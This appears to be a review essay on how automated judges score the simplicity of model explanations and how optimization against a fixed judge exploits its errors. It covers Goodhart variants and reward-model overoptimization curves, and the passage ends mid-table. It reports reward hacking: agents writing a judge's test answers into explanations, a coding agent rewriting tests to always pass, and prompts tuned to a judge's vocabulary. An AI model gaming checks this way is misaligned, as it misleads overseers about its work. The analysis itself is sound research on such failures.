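# Optimizing explanations against a fixed automated judge of simplicity

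## How automated judges measure the simplicity of an explanation

Many machine-learning models don't show how they reach their outputs, and interpretability research tries to explain this. An explanation here is any text, formula or selection of inputs offered as an account of why a model gives its outputs. Long or tangled explanations are hard to use, so researchers score explanations for simplicity. They often use a program to do this because asking people is slow. The judge is whatever assigns the score: a formula, a program, a language model or a person. When the judge is automated, developers can also adjust explanations until the score goes up, so it matters a good deal what the judge computes.

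*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) starts from SHAP, a standard method that gives each input of a model a positive or negative number for how far it moved the prediction. For one house in a house-price model, SHAP attributed $16,382.07 to 2,090 square feet of living area and $16,216.99 to a second floor of 983 square feet. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o can turn these two entries into one 31-word sentence, which rounds the effects to about $16,400 and $16,200. A second component, the Grader, then marks the sentence. It uses GPT-4o, under separate prompts, to mark accuracy (0 or 1), completeness (0 to 2) and fluency (0 to 4), each averaged over five runs. It marks conciseness with a formula. If the sentence has L words, the explanation has F features, and the operator has set M as the largest ideal number of words per feature, the mark is 4 when L is at most FM, 0 when L is at least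 2FM, and 4 × (2 − L/FM) in between. With L = 31 and F = 2, the house sentence scores 4 × (2 − 31/20) = 1.8 if M is 10, and the full 4 if M is 16. Weights then bring the four marks to the same range, for a total of at most 16.

None of these marks compares the sentence with the house-price model. The accuracy mark compares it with the SHAP numbers, and if those misdescribe the model, an accurate sentence repeats the mistake. The marks therefore don't measure faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the model's output. Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation seems right to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) shows the difference by keeping an explanation the same while replacing the system it describes with one that decides differently. In the house example,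 the replacement might be a model that prices by postcode alone. The reader finds the explanation as convincing as before, because its wording hasn't changed, but it is now unfaithful.

Simulatability is how well a reader can predict a model's behaviour from the explanation alone. The house sentence has low simulatability because nobody could use it to work out what the model would predict for a house of 1,500 square feet. Legibility is how easily a reader can follow a piece of reasoning and find its errors. It matters most when the explanation is an argument, such as a worked solution to a maths problem.

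An automated simplicity score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality people want. A fixed judge is one whose rules or weights stay the same while someone optimizes explanations against it. The conciseness formula is fixed once the operator has chosen M, and GPT-4o is fixed as long as its version and prompt do not change. Zytek and colleagues optimized mildly against their judge. They used software to generate example sentences, kept those with perfect scores for accuracy, completeness and fluency and at least 3.5 for conciseness, and added them to the prompt of the model that writes the sentences.

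Simplicity matters because a person must be able to use the explanation, for instance to catch a mistake or decide whether to rely on a prediction. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, note that a decision tree with five nodes is clearly more interpretable than one with 5,000, but that it is unclear whether a designer should first cut the number of nodes or shorten the paths. The answer may well depend on the reader. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, give an example from genomics, where a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different interpretation of the same model. Schuff and colleagues go further and argue that the quality of an explanation exists only relative to a group of readers. An automated judge therefore stands in for a particular group of readers,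 even if its designer has not specified which.

Automated judges replace people because they are cheaper and faster. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) recounts a taxonomy of evaluation that runs from real people on real tasks, through people on simplified tasks, to "functionally grounded" evaluation, which uses no human subjects. The difference in price is large. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 participants to compare sixteen settings of one type of explanation in two invented domains, and only 367 passed the screening. Zytek and colleagues generated and graded 2,197 sentences for about $8.44. Tanprasert and Kauchak observe in *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric* (2021) that human evaluation is impractical for development and tuning, where a developer wants a result after every change.

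### Readability formulas

A readability formula takes a text and estimates its difficulty from a few counts. The best known goes back to Rudolf Flesch's doctoral dissertation of 1943. He worked from reading tests for schoolchildren, and his formula predicted the school grade of children who could answer at least three quarters of the questions on a passage. In 1975 Kincaid and colleagues refitted a later version for the US Navy, using 531 Navy personnel and 18 passages from training manuals. The result is the Flesch-Kincaid grade:

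0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

A lower Flesch-Kincaid grade means an easier text. An explanation of 20 words and 30 syllables, written as one sentence, scores 0.39 × 20 + 11.8 × 1.5 − 15.59 = 9.91. Putting a full stop after every fifth word cuts the average sentence to five words and leaves the syllables per word unchanged, so the grade becomes 0.39 × 5 + 11.8 × 1.5 − 15.59 = 4.06. The grade falls by almost six although no word has changed and the text is probably no longer grammatical.

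The formula does not account for grammar, word order, meaning, truth or total length. Both of its inputs are averages, so a ten-page explanation can score the same as one of its paragraphs.

Tanprasert and Kauchak tested random full stops, along with five other crude edits, on the output of five text-simplification programs. They altered between 10% and 100% of the sentences and averaged every experiment over 100 runs. Adding one full stop at a random point in each sentence cut the Flesch-Kincaid grade of a program named Dress-Ls from 5.02 to 1.42. When they also replaced the longest word of each sentence with "the", the grade fell to 0.16, and the same edits took another program, Hybrid, slightly below zero. Two other standard scores changed much less when only the full stops were added. BLEU, which measures overlap with a human-written simplification, fell from 0.237 to 0.195. SARI, which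 also takes the original sentence into account, fell from 0.363 to 0.361. Dress-Ls already had the best BLEU and SARI scores, and adding full stops to a tenth of its sentences was enough to give it the best Flesch-Kincaid grade as well.

Random insertions of "the" had little effect because each one lowers the average number of syllables per word but lengthens the sentence. In the 20-word example, an extra "the" raises the grade from 9.91 to 10.02. The five programs are long out of date, but that hardly affects the result because the weakness is in the formula. Any program whose output contains too many short sentences will benefit from it, intentionally or not.

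Developers have also used the formula as a training target. *Keep it Simple* (2021) included it in the simplicity score used to train a text generator, because it is easy to compute. The paper used the commercial Lexile score only for evaluation after training, because Lexile's owners have not published the implementation.

Readability formulas and similar measures correlate only weakly with human ratings of simplicity, even when nobody is optimizing against them. *Readability Measures and Automatic Text Simplification* (Cardon and Doğruöz, 2025) compared eight traditional formulas and 1,066 linguistic features with ratings of 600 simplified sentences, each rated by 15 crowdworkers. The strongest correlation with rated simplicity was about 0.2, which accounts for less than 5% of the variation, and none of the eight formulas was among the ten strongest measures. However, the human ratings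 are themselves a questionable standard. *The Fewer Splits are Better* (2023) argues that studies of sentence splitting mostly asked people whether a text looked simpler, which reveals little about whether they could read it more easily.

### Counts of words, rules and terms

A count tallies the parts of an explanation in a known format, such as the words in a sentence, the rules in a list, the leaves of a tree, or the non-zero coefficients in a linear formula. A formula with few non-zero coefficients is sparse. Statisticians have two standard ways to produce one: they can cap the number of non-zero coefficients, or they can penalize the coefficients' absolute size, as the LASSO does, which drives many of them to exactly zero. Murdoch and colleagues say that if only a handful of coefficients are non-zero, a practitioner can treat each corresponding variable as meaningfully related to the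 outcome and interpret the coefficient's sign and size. They add that the set of variables must be stable, and that nobody should interpret the coefficients if a small change in the data produces a different set.

Counts are easy to compute and transparent, and extra full stops don't change a count of rules or coefficients. But a count gives every unit the same weight, however hard it is to understand. For example, the formula price = 8 × area + 5 × age has two terms. If q is defined as 8 × area + 5 × age, the formula becomes price = q, which has one term. The reader still needs the definition of q, but the count leaves it out.

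Counts also can't be compared across formats, as *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) points out for tree depth and numbers of coefficients. A tree of depth four can have sixteen leaves, but these counts don't determine whether it is simpler than a linear formula with sixteen coefficients.

Higher conciseness can also offset lower accuracy in a total score. The sentences that Zytek and colleagues generated with no examples in the prompt averaged 4.00 out of 4 for accuracy and 0.85 for conciseness. With five hand-written examples, accuracy fell to 3.11 and conciseness rose to 3.67. Fluency also rose, and the total increased from 11.3 to 13.7, so anyone selecting by the total would have picked the less accurate set. Part of the drop in accuracy may be the judge's error, for reasons given below.

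Schuff and colleagues compared several proxy scores with crowdworkers' ratings of question-answering systems. Two of these scores were the number of facts and the number of words in an explanation. Overall, the proxy scores correlated poorly with the ratings. They also became less informative the more often researchers used them, an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target.

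### Description length

Description length measures explanations in bits, which puts every format on one scale. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017) similarly defines model complexity as the amount of information that a model contains. The judge takes an explanation and a language for writing it down, and the score is the length of the shortest message in that language that reproduces the explanation. For a general programming language, no algorithm can find the shortest message in every case, so in practice people use a particular code or a compression program instead.

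A description-length score often has a second part, the number of bits needed to correct the explanation's errors. Suppose a model has accepted or rejected 100 loan applications, and a 30-bit rule reproduces 95 of its decisions. Correcting the other five takes about 6.7 bits to specify the number of exceptions and about 26.2 bits to identify them, since there are some 75 million ways to choose five applications from 100. The total is about 63 bits, compared with 100 bits for listing every decision, so the rule is useful. A longer rule with fewer exceptions might or might not reduce the total further. Unlike a readability formula, description length penalizes an explanation that gets the model's outputs wrong. It still doesn't measure faithfulness in the strict sense, because a rule can match the outputs and have nothing to do with how the model produced them.

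It also leaves out the reader, and the way it does so takes a little mathematics. Write K<sub>U</sub>(x) for the length of the shortest program in language U that prints the text x. For any other general programming language V, somebody can write an interpreter, which is a program in U that runs programs written in V. Put the interpreter in front of the shortest V-program for x, and the result is a U-program for x. Hence

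K<sub>U</sub>(x) ≤ K<sub>V</sub>(x) + c

where c is the length of the interpreter and does not depend on x. The same argument works with U and V exchanged. So a change of reference language changes the description length of any text by at most a constant.

The constant becomes negligible as x grows without limit, but it can matter for explanations because they are short. A paragraph of 500 characters takes 4,000 bits at eight bits per character, and an interpreter can easily be longer than that. The theorem therefore allows explanation A to be much shorter than explanation B in one language and much longer in another.

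A judge with its own dictionary can rate a difficult text as very simple. Suppose the judge's language includes a list of 1,024 stored texts. A message that begins with 0 spells out a text as usual, while a message that begins with 1 continues with a ten-digit binary number that picks out an entry in the list. Every stored text then takes 11 bits, whatever its length, and every other text takes one bit more than before. If one entry is a 500-character paragraph full of undefined technical terms, its score drops from about 4,000 bits to 11. The paragraph is no easier for a person without the list, who must either read it in full or make sense of an eleven-digit code. The theorem still holds, because the dictionary is part of the constant.

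A language model that assigns a probability to each next word also defines a code, in which a word of probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A word with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a word with probability 1/1000 takes about ten. Psycholinguists call this quantity surprisal. Phrases that were common in the model's training text take few bits, but whether they are also easy for a person depends on how much of the same material that person has read.

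### Language models that grade or answer

Most people who use a language model as a judge ask it for a verdict instead of using code lengths. In the rubric version, the model receives the explanation, any reference material and a set of written instructions, and returns a score. The instructions take work to get right. With an early accuracy prompt in *Explingo*, GPT-4o rejected sentences that only left out a value and accepted sentences that had the right numbers but the wrong direction of effect. After the prompts were revised by hand, its scores agreed with human labels on 96% of 50 test cases for accuracy and 96% of another 50 for completeness.

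Agreement on fifty cases did not guarantee agreement elsewhere. The hand-written examples for a data set on malware in PDF files used relative phrases such as "the larger file size". In the two best-scoring setups, the generated sentences for this data set averaged 0.00 out of 4 for accuracy, possibly because the judge had no information about typical file sizes. On mushrooms, GPT-4o gave no credit to a sentence that reported its SHAP values correctly. Zytek and colleagues speculate that safety training may have made the model cautious about calling mushrooms edible or poisonous. In either case, the score depended on something the rubric does not mention.

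In the other version, the language model must use the explanation. Singh and colleagues print a fitted model as text, give GPT-4o the text and a question, such as what the model predicts for a certain input, and check the answer. The score is the share of correct answers. This measures simulatability directly, requires no volunteers and applies to both trees and formulas. The simulator is a language model, though, and Singh and colleagues say they want tools that software agents can interpret. A program will work through a long table of coefficients that most people would abandon. The score also doesn't measure effort, since a correct answer counts the same whether it takes one step or forty, and it omits anything the questions don't cover.

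In *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models' grades of prose match people's experience of reading it. They combined a public set of eye-movement recordings from 360 native English speakers with new recordings of 278 adults who speak English as a second language. The readers saw paragraphs from 30 *Guardian* articles, some in the original version and some simplified by language teachers. For each text, the researchers computed how much easier the simplified version was to read, based on the time spent on words, the share of words skipped and the number of backward jumps. They then correlated this gain with the change in each judge's score. Because both versions have the same content, the article's topic cannot produce the correlation.

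Six traditional formulas, several trained systems, two commercial products and six prompted language models, including GPT-5, mostly showed low correlations with reading ease, and many of the correlations were not statistically significant. Newer methods did no better than old ones. The measure that tended to do best was average surprisal, a code length per word, computed with Pythia 70M, which is very small by current standards and far smaller than the prompted models. Average surprisal still has limits as a judge of explanations. Like Flesch-Kincaid, it ignores total length because it is an average per word, and ease of reading is different from understanding.

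### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

Lage and colleagues tested people on decision sets, which are closer than news articles to real explanations of a model. A decision set is a list of if-then rules, and these were written by hand to resemble the output of a learning system. The rules covered the food preferences of imaginary aliens or the medicines they should take, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to work out what the system would recommend, check a given recommendation, or decide whether a change to the input would alter the recommendation's correctness. The experimenters varied the number of lines (2, 5 or 10), the number of terms in each rule's output (2 or 5), the number of new concepts (1, 3 or 5) and how often input conditions recurred (2 to 5 times). A new concept is a combination of conditions that the rules use repeatedly, either defined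 once under its own name or written out wherever it applied.

The time estimates in the table come from their regressions on correct answers. The medicine and recipe versions give the two ends of each range. The other columns follow from how three of the judges work, if each line of the explanation counts as one sentence.

| Change to the explanation | Readers' time | Flesch-Kincaid grade | Number of lines | Description length |
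|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more new concept | about 6 s longer | no direct effect | one more if it has a name, otherwise none | longer by the definition |
| One more line | 1.0 to 1.2 s longer | none, if the line is of average length | one more | longer by the line |
| One more output term per rule | 1.6 to 2.4 s longer | usually higher | none | slightly longer |
| One more repetition of a condition, at equal length | no reliable effect | little or none | none | slightly shorter in many codes |
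| A name for a concept in place of the written-out version | 8 to 13 s longer | usually lower | one more per concept | shorter if the concept recurs often enough |

New concepts had a statistically significant effect in both versions of the experiment. The two length effects were weaker, and their p-values in the regression table pass the corrected threshold only in the medicine version, although Lage and colleagues name the recipe version in the accompanying text. Repetition had no significant effect in either version, and they note that designers of decision sets had been putting their effort into reducing it.

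A line count at least rises, as it should, when an explanation gets longer. But it weighs a definition the same as any other line, even though each concept added roughly six seconds to readers' time and each line added roughly one. The Flesch-Kincaid grade can stay the same when either a line or a concept is added.

Naming a concept can improve an explanation's automated scores but make it slower to read. A name allows shorter sentences, which improves the Flesch-Kincaid score, and it also reduces the description length once the concept recurs often enough. But Lage and colleagues found, unexpectedly, that readers took longer with several simple lines than with fewer, longer ones. They suggest that the separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan, or that two lines simply take longer to process than one, and they leave the question to further experiments. Readers were slower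 even though the definitions were on the same screen. This matters for a judge with its own dictionary because readers without the definitions would presumably fare worse, though the experiment did not test that.

These results transfer only to a limited extent, because the participants were crowdworkers, mostly from the United States and Canada, who had passed practice questions, and the explanations were short lists of rules about aliens. But the order of the effects was much the same across both domains and all three tasks, which is somewhat reassuring.

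Language-model judges have no column in the table because their response depends on the prompt. None of the four marks in *Explingo* is for new concepts. A judge that answers questions would detect a new concept only if it led to a wrong answer. Human participants had instructions to put accuracy before speed, and added concepts slowed them down but caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. A judge that answered exactly as they did, and was scored only on correct answers, might therefore have rated an explanation with five new concepts about as simple as an explanation with one.

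## What optimization against a fixed score selects

Suppose a developer generates many explanations of the same model and keeps the one with the highest score. Write that score as

J = T + e

where T is how well the intended reader understands the model after reading the explanation, and e is the judge's error. The developer sees only the sum. An explanation can come out on top because T is high, because e is high, or because both are fairly high, so choosing the highest J also tends to choose a high e. This happens even if the judge's errors average zero over all the candidates, because the winner is not a typical candidate.

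Let T and e be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so that an average explanation has T = 0. Their sum, J, then has a standard deviation of about 1.414. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the highest-scoring of 100 candidates has an expected J of 2.51 × 1.414, or about 3.55. Since T and e have the same distribution, each contributes half of this on average, and the expected T is about 1.77. The selected explanation is better than average, but on average half of its score is the judge's error. With an error-free judge, the expected T would be about 2.51.

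When the variances differ, T's expected share of J is Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(e)), a formula that appears in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If e has variance 4, the winner's expected J rises to 5.61 and its expected T falls to 1.12, so the winner scores higher under the noisier judge even though its T is lower. Averaging several judges reduces e to the extent that their errors are independent. As Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, an error that is the same for every candidate does no harm because it doesn't change the ranking.

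### Rare large errors

With independent normal errors, expected T keeps rising with the number of candidates, although more and more slowly. After a small change to the example, more searching can lower expected T. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 contains a loophole, such as a long passage that the judge's dictionary stores as a single entry, and therefore has J = 10 although T = 0. All other candidates are as before.

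| Candidates | J, normal errors | T, normal errors | J, with the loophole | T, with the loophole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.25 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 4.16 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 8.01 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 10.00 | 0.00 |

A developer who tries 100 candidates will hardly notice the loophole. With 1,000 candidates, the winner contains it about 63% of the time, and the expected T is lower than with ten, even though the score has almost doubled.

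El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove a more general result for the same model. As selection gets stricter, how the score relates to the goal among the top candidates depends on the tails of the two distributions, that is, on how quickly large values become rare. A normally distributed error exceeds four standard deviations about 700 times less often than it exceeds two. In a heavy-tailed distribution, large values become rare more slowly. Under a power law with exponent 3.5, for example, errors beyond 20 are only about six times rarer than errors beyond 10.

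Suppose that T lies between 0 and 1, that errors follow this power law, and that the developer keeps only explanations that score at least 10. An explanation with T = 1 is kept if its error is at least 9. Errors above 9 average 15, so the average J of these kept explanations is 16. An explanation with T = 0 needs an error of at least 10, and errors above 10 average 16.7, so the average J is 16.7. Among the explanations kept, those that teach the reader nothing therefore score higher on average, and the correlation between score and quality is negative. As selection gets stricter, the expected T first rises and then drops back to that of a randomly chosen candidate.

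How reliable the score is at the top depends on how the tail of the true gains compares with the tail of the errors. If large true gains are sufficiently more common than large errors, the score becomes an excellent guide at the top. For explanations there is some reason to fear the opposite, because T has a ceiling (a reader can't understand a model more than completely) while the error can be very large, as with the judge that has its own dictionary. But this is only an argument, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't measure the errors of any real judge of explanations.

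They also give a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors. If the score and the goal have correlation ρ over all candidates, keeping a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, that limit is the top 14%. Keeping the top 1%, roughly equivalent to picking the best of 100, requires a correlation of 0.99995. In Cardon and Doğruöz's comparison of measures with human ratings of simplicity, the strongest measure had a correlation of about 0.2. The rule overstates the risk when the goal is also heavy-tailed. In one such example, the harm began only around the top one in four million.

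### When optimization stays harmless

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that errors are independent of the goal. They sort the outcomes by what happens as the score threshold rises. If the score stays informative and T goes to its maximum, there is no Goodhart effect. The effect is benign if the correlation fades to zero but T still goes to its maximum, weak if T stays below some level short of the maximum, and strong if T sinks to its minimum. (El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" for any negative correlation among the top scores, so the power-law example above is strong in their terms and only weak in these.)

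The normal case is benign, and it remains benign when T and e are correlated, provided that T varies more than e does. Among candidates that score above a high threshold m, the expected T is approximately

m × (Var(T) + Cov(T, e)) / (Var(T) + Var(e) + 2 Cov(T, e))

The proviso is easy to overlook. Suppose T has variance 1, e has variance 4, and their covariance is −1.5. This could happen if the judge gives high scores to technical vocabulary that readers find hard. The fraction is then −0.5/2, so T falls on average by a quarter of a point for every point that J rises. This happens even without heavy tails, because the judge's errors vary more than the real differences between explanations and tend to favour the worse ones.

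Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a strong case, in which the errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest where T is lowest. Oddly, T falls faster in this case when the errors have a lighter tail. So a developer can't tell how optimization will affect T from the weight of the tail alone, and would also need to know which explanations have the large errors. That is hard to find out without asking readers, whom the judge was meant to replace.

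### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure fails as a target: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart is the J = T + e model with independent noise. GPT-4o doesn't always give the same text the same mark, which is a reason to average over several runs, as Zytek and colleagues did. If a developer grades 100 equally clear explanations once each, the top mark goes to the luckiest one and would probably fall on a second grading. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest variant to beat, using Bayesian statistics to discount each score by the share that noise probably contributed. The discount corrects the developer's expectations, but it changes the winner only if some scores are noisier than others, for instance because one explanation was scored on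 five test questions and another on fifty.

In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds over the ordinary range fails outside it. Cutting sentences from 40 words to 20 probably helps most readers. But the Flesch-Kincaid grade keeps falling until every sentence is a single one-syllable word, which gives the minimum grade of 0.39 + 11.8 − 15.59 = −3.40 and explains nothing. Gao and colleagues give the opposite example, a judge that learns from ordinary answers that longer is better and then rewards length without limit. *Embedded Agency* notes that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour changes sharply as optimization gets stronger.

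A score can also correlate with understanding without contributing to it. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes this causal variant as one in which intervening on the proxy may fail to affect the goal. Explanations that mention few inputs tend to be easy to understand, partly because simple models have few inputs. Deleting inputs from the explanation of a complicated model raises the score but does not make the model any simpler. Wahi reports what looks like a real case from a production system that identifies defects and gives a rationale for each. A revised prompt adopted vocabulary that a language-model judge rewarded, which raised the share of rationales that passed from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the precision of the defect identification did not change. This is a single self-reported incident, but it involved an automated judge scoring explanations.

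Adversarial Goodhart involves someone who knows the measure and has their own aims. For example, a lender may want to hide that its model uses postcodes. If the judge counts terms, the lender can combine the postcodes into one variable named "regional stability", which hides them and improves the simplicity score.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, that the regressional one is not really what Goodhart meant, and that some categories are based on statistics but another is based on agents. These complaints are fair, and the categories do overlap. Wahi's case, for example, would be adversarial if the prompt's writer had studied the judge and set out to fool it. The labels still help in choosing a remedy, because more measurements help with noise but not with a renamed postcode.

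### Sampling, training and reading the tests

How soon a search finds the judge's errors depends on the search method. Best-of-n selection draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. It doesn't change the generator, so it can return only what the generator already produces. A loophole that occurs once in 1,000 candidates has an even chance of appearing within about 700 draws, while one that occurs once in a billion is unlikely to appear in any practical number of draws.

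Reinforcement learning changes the generator. After each round of scoring, training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, and the next round starts from the updated generator. If one output exploits a loophole in the judge, later outputs can come to exploit it regularly, and outputs that were very unlikely at the start become common. The prover-verifier experiments use this kind of training to teach one model to write solutions that a smaller model, acting as the judge, accepts. Revising a prompt is an intermediate case. When Zytek and colleagues added top-scoring sentences to their prompt, the language model's weights stayed the same, but whatever the judge had overrated in those sentences could influence every later one.

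An agent that can read the questions a simulatability judge will use can write the answers into its explanation, so its first candidate may get full marks. The number of candidates is then a poor measure of the optimization pressure. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a further step, in which a coding agent rewrites the tests so that they always pass.

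Researchers often measure optimization pressure by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the optimized system has the same output distribution as the original and grows as the two distributions become more different. For best-of-n, the standard formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for n = 100. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable effect, so KL divergence isn't a good way to compare pressure across methods.

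Harm doesn't require a large divergence either. Wahi gives a toy system with five possible outputs, whose true quality initially averages 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the judge overrates two rare, poor outputs, best-of-n first raises true quality to about 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10. If it instead overrates the most common output, which is worthless, quality declines from the start. A small search is therefore safe only if the judge scores ordinary explanations accurately.

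### Overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements in 2022, with models from the GPT-3 family. Since human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model (a language model that outputs a score) with six billion parameters as the "gold" judge in place of people. It labelled pairs of answers, and smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from the labels to act as proxies. The researchers then optimized against a fixed proxy and tracked the gold score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

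R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve is a parabola. It rises to α²/4β at d = α/2β and then falls, while the proxy's own score keeps climbing. The researchers chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000 and then tested it with n up to 60,000, where it still held. They attribute the shortfall in α mainly to regressional Goodhart and β mainly to extremal Goodhart. Larger proxies and more training data moved the curve upwards. Adding a penalty on divergence during reinforcement learning had about the same effect as stopping earlier.

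They also predicted that retraining the proxy k times on fresh labels during optimization, instead of keeping it fixed, would raise the final gold score by β × d × log k, assuming α and β stay constant. According to Wang and colleagues, later work on repeated retraining found slower overoptimization, but smaller gains with each repetition.

Other results since 2022 mostly agree on the shape of the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model, and used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard. Correcting for answer length did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse. Wang and colleagues also report that judges that reason before giving a score did better than answer-only judges on validation tasks,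 but that this advantage shrank and often reversed once another model optimized against them. Agreement with human labels on a fixed test set may therefore be a poor basis for choosing a judge of explanations.

A constant error never causes the eventual decline, and neither do independent normal errors, so Wang and colleagues go too far in calling the decline a structural guarantee.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports the most recent measurements of how the highest gold score that optimization can reach depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. The gold judge had 70 billion parameters, the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and best-of-n used up to 8,192 candidates on each of 128 prompts. For M from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score grew in line with √log M. For the smallest proxy, this curve accounted for 99.2%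 of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line, but log M without the root did almost as well, at 99.0%.

Aouad and colleagues derive the curve from a model in which a developer picks among independent normal variables with the help of comparisons, which is close to the J = T + e example. In that model the true gain can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the permitted divergence, and p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit from about 3.8σ to 5.2σ, so 500 times the data buys a little over a third more. For a fixed judge, M no longer changes. Once K has passed roughly log(pM), more optimization can't raise the limit on T, though it can still raise J.

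In both studies, the researchers used the gold score to locate the peak. A developer who sees only J can't do that, because J keeps rising past the peak. The gold judges were also models, and they scored general answers to prompts, not explanations of a model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want. Human understanding could therefore start to decline earlier than the curves suggest.

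### Adding a term for fidelity

The judge could reward fidelity as well as simplicity, where fidelity is the share of the model's decisions that the explanation reproduces. This would exclude the crudest failures, such as random full stops and empty explanations, because nobody could reproduce any decisions from them. Other failures can still occur, as a constructed example shows.

A lender's model rejects applicants with low incomes. It also rejects young applicants from certain postcodes, whatever they earn. One candidate explanation states the full rule and scores 0.60 for simplicity and 1.00 for fidelity. Another says only "low income" and scores 0.95 and 0.90. With equal weights, the partial rule wins by 0.925 to 0.80. If w is the weight on fidelity, the full rule wins only when

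w + 0.60(1 − w) > 0.90w + 0.95(1 − w)

which simplifies to 0.10w > 0.35(1 − w), so fidelity needs more than about 0.78 of the total weight.

With a fidelity of 0.90, the partial rule is wrong about a tenth of applicants, and that tenth consists of every young person with an adequate income from those postcodes. Optimization favours this kind of omission. Dropping the postcode clause raises simplicity by 0.35 and lowers fidelity by the share of applicants the clause affects, so with equal weights, optimization drops the clause whenever it affects fewer than 35% of them.

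The weight on fidelity needed to prevent this depends on how many applicants the clause affects. If it affected 2% of applicants instead of 10%, fidelity would need about 0.95 of the weight, and at 1% it would need about 0.97. At such weights simplicity hardly counts, and a long list of special cases can outscore a rule that people could use. Requiring a fidelity of at least 0.95 would exclude the partial rule when the clause affects 10% of applicants but accept it when the clause affects 2%. Measuring fidelity separately for each group would expose the omission, but only if somebody had thought of young applicants from those postcodes as a group.

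Which explanation has the shorter total description length depends on the number of applicants, even though counting the explanation and its corrections in the same bits appears to avoid the choice of weights. If the postcode clause takes 40 characters, or 320 bits, the partial rule has the shorter total for 100 applicants, because correcting its ten mistakes takes about 51 bits. For 1,000 applicants and 100 mistakes, the corrections take about 474 bits, so the full rule has the shorter total, although the lender's model and both explanations are unchanged.

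*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) makes a related case for keeping such weights out of the optimization. It shows that, under certain conditions, building a user's priorities into the training of a system that predicts probabilities destroys information that no later adjustment can recover. Doing so can still be worthwhile when users lack the time or attention to apply their priorities themselves. The lender's case is loosely similar. A search that keeps only the candidate with the highest total discards the postcode clause before anyone has seen it. If the search instead reports both scores and keeps both candidates, a reader can still ask what the extra 0.10 of fidelity consists of.

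The fidelity score also has errors, because developers usually estimate it from a sample. If the clause affects 2% of applicants and the test set contains 50 chosen at random, there is a 36% chance that it affects none of them. In that case, "low income" scores 1.00 for fidelity, and no fidelity weight below 1 would make the full rule score higher overall.

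## Explanations that exploit gaps in the judge's tests

A search with access to a judge's questions can fit its explanations to them. In the *Agentic-imodels* study of May 2026, Singh and colleagues ran this kind of search on regression models, which predict a number from the columns of a table. GPT-4o answered questions about each model using its printed description.

### A search over models and their descriptions

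A coding agent, a language model that can write and run programs, did the searching. It edited a single file of code that determines how a predictive model learns from data, how it predicts, and what text it prints as its description. In each round, the agent changed the code, ran two evaluations and saved the results. The first evaluation measured prediction error on 65 public data sets and ranked the model against others. The second measured the share of 43 questions that GPT-4o answered correctly from the description alone.

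To create a question, the evaluation program generates data from a known formula, such as y = 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus some noise, where a third input x₂ has no effect. It then fits the model to these data. Ridge regression, a standard linear method, prints roughly y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01. A question might ask what this model predicts when x₀ = 2 and the other inputs are zero. The correct answer is 5.97, and the grading allows a small numerical tolerance. In the paper's illustration, GPT-4o passed three of four questions about this equation. The other required finding the input that produces a given output, and GPT-4o failed it even though the equation is sufficient to calculate the answer.

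Singh and colleagues used 200 questions of six kinds. They let the agent work with 43 development questions and held out the other 157 as a test.

| Kind of question | What it asks | Development | Held-out |
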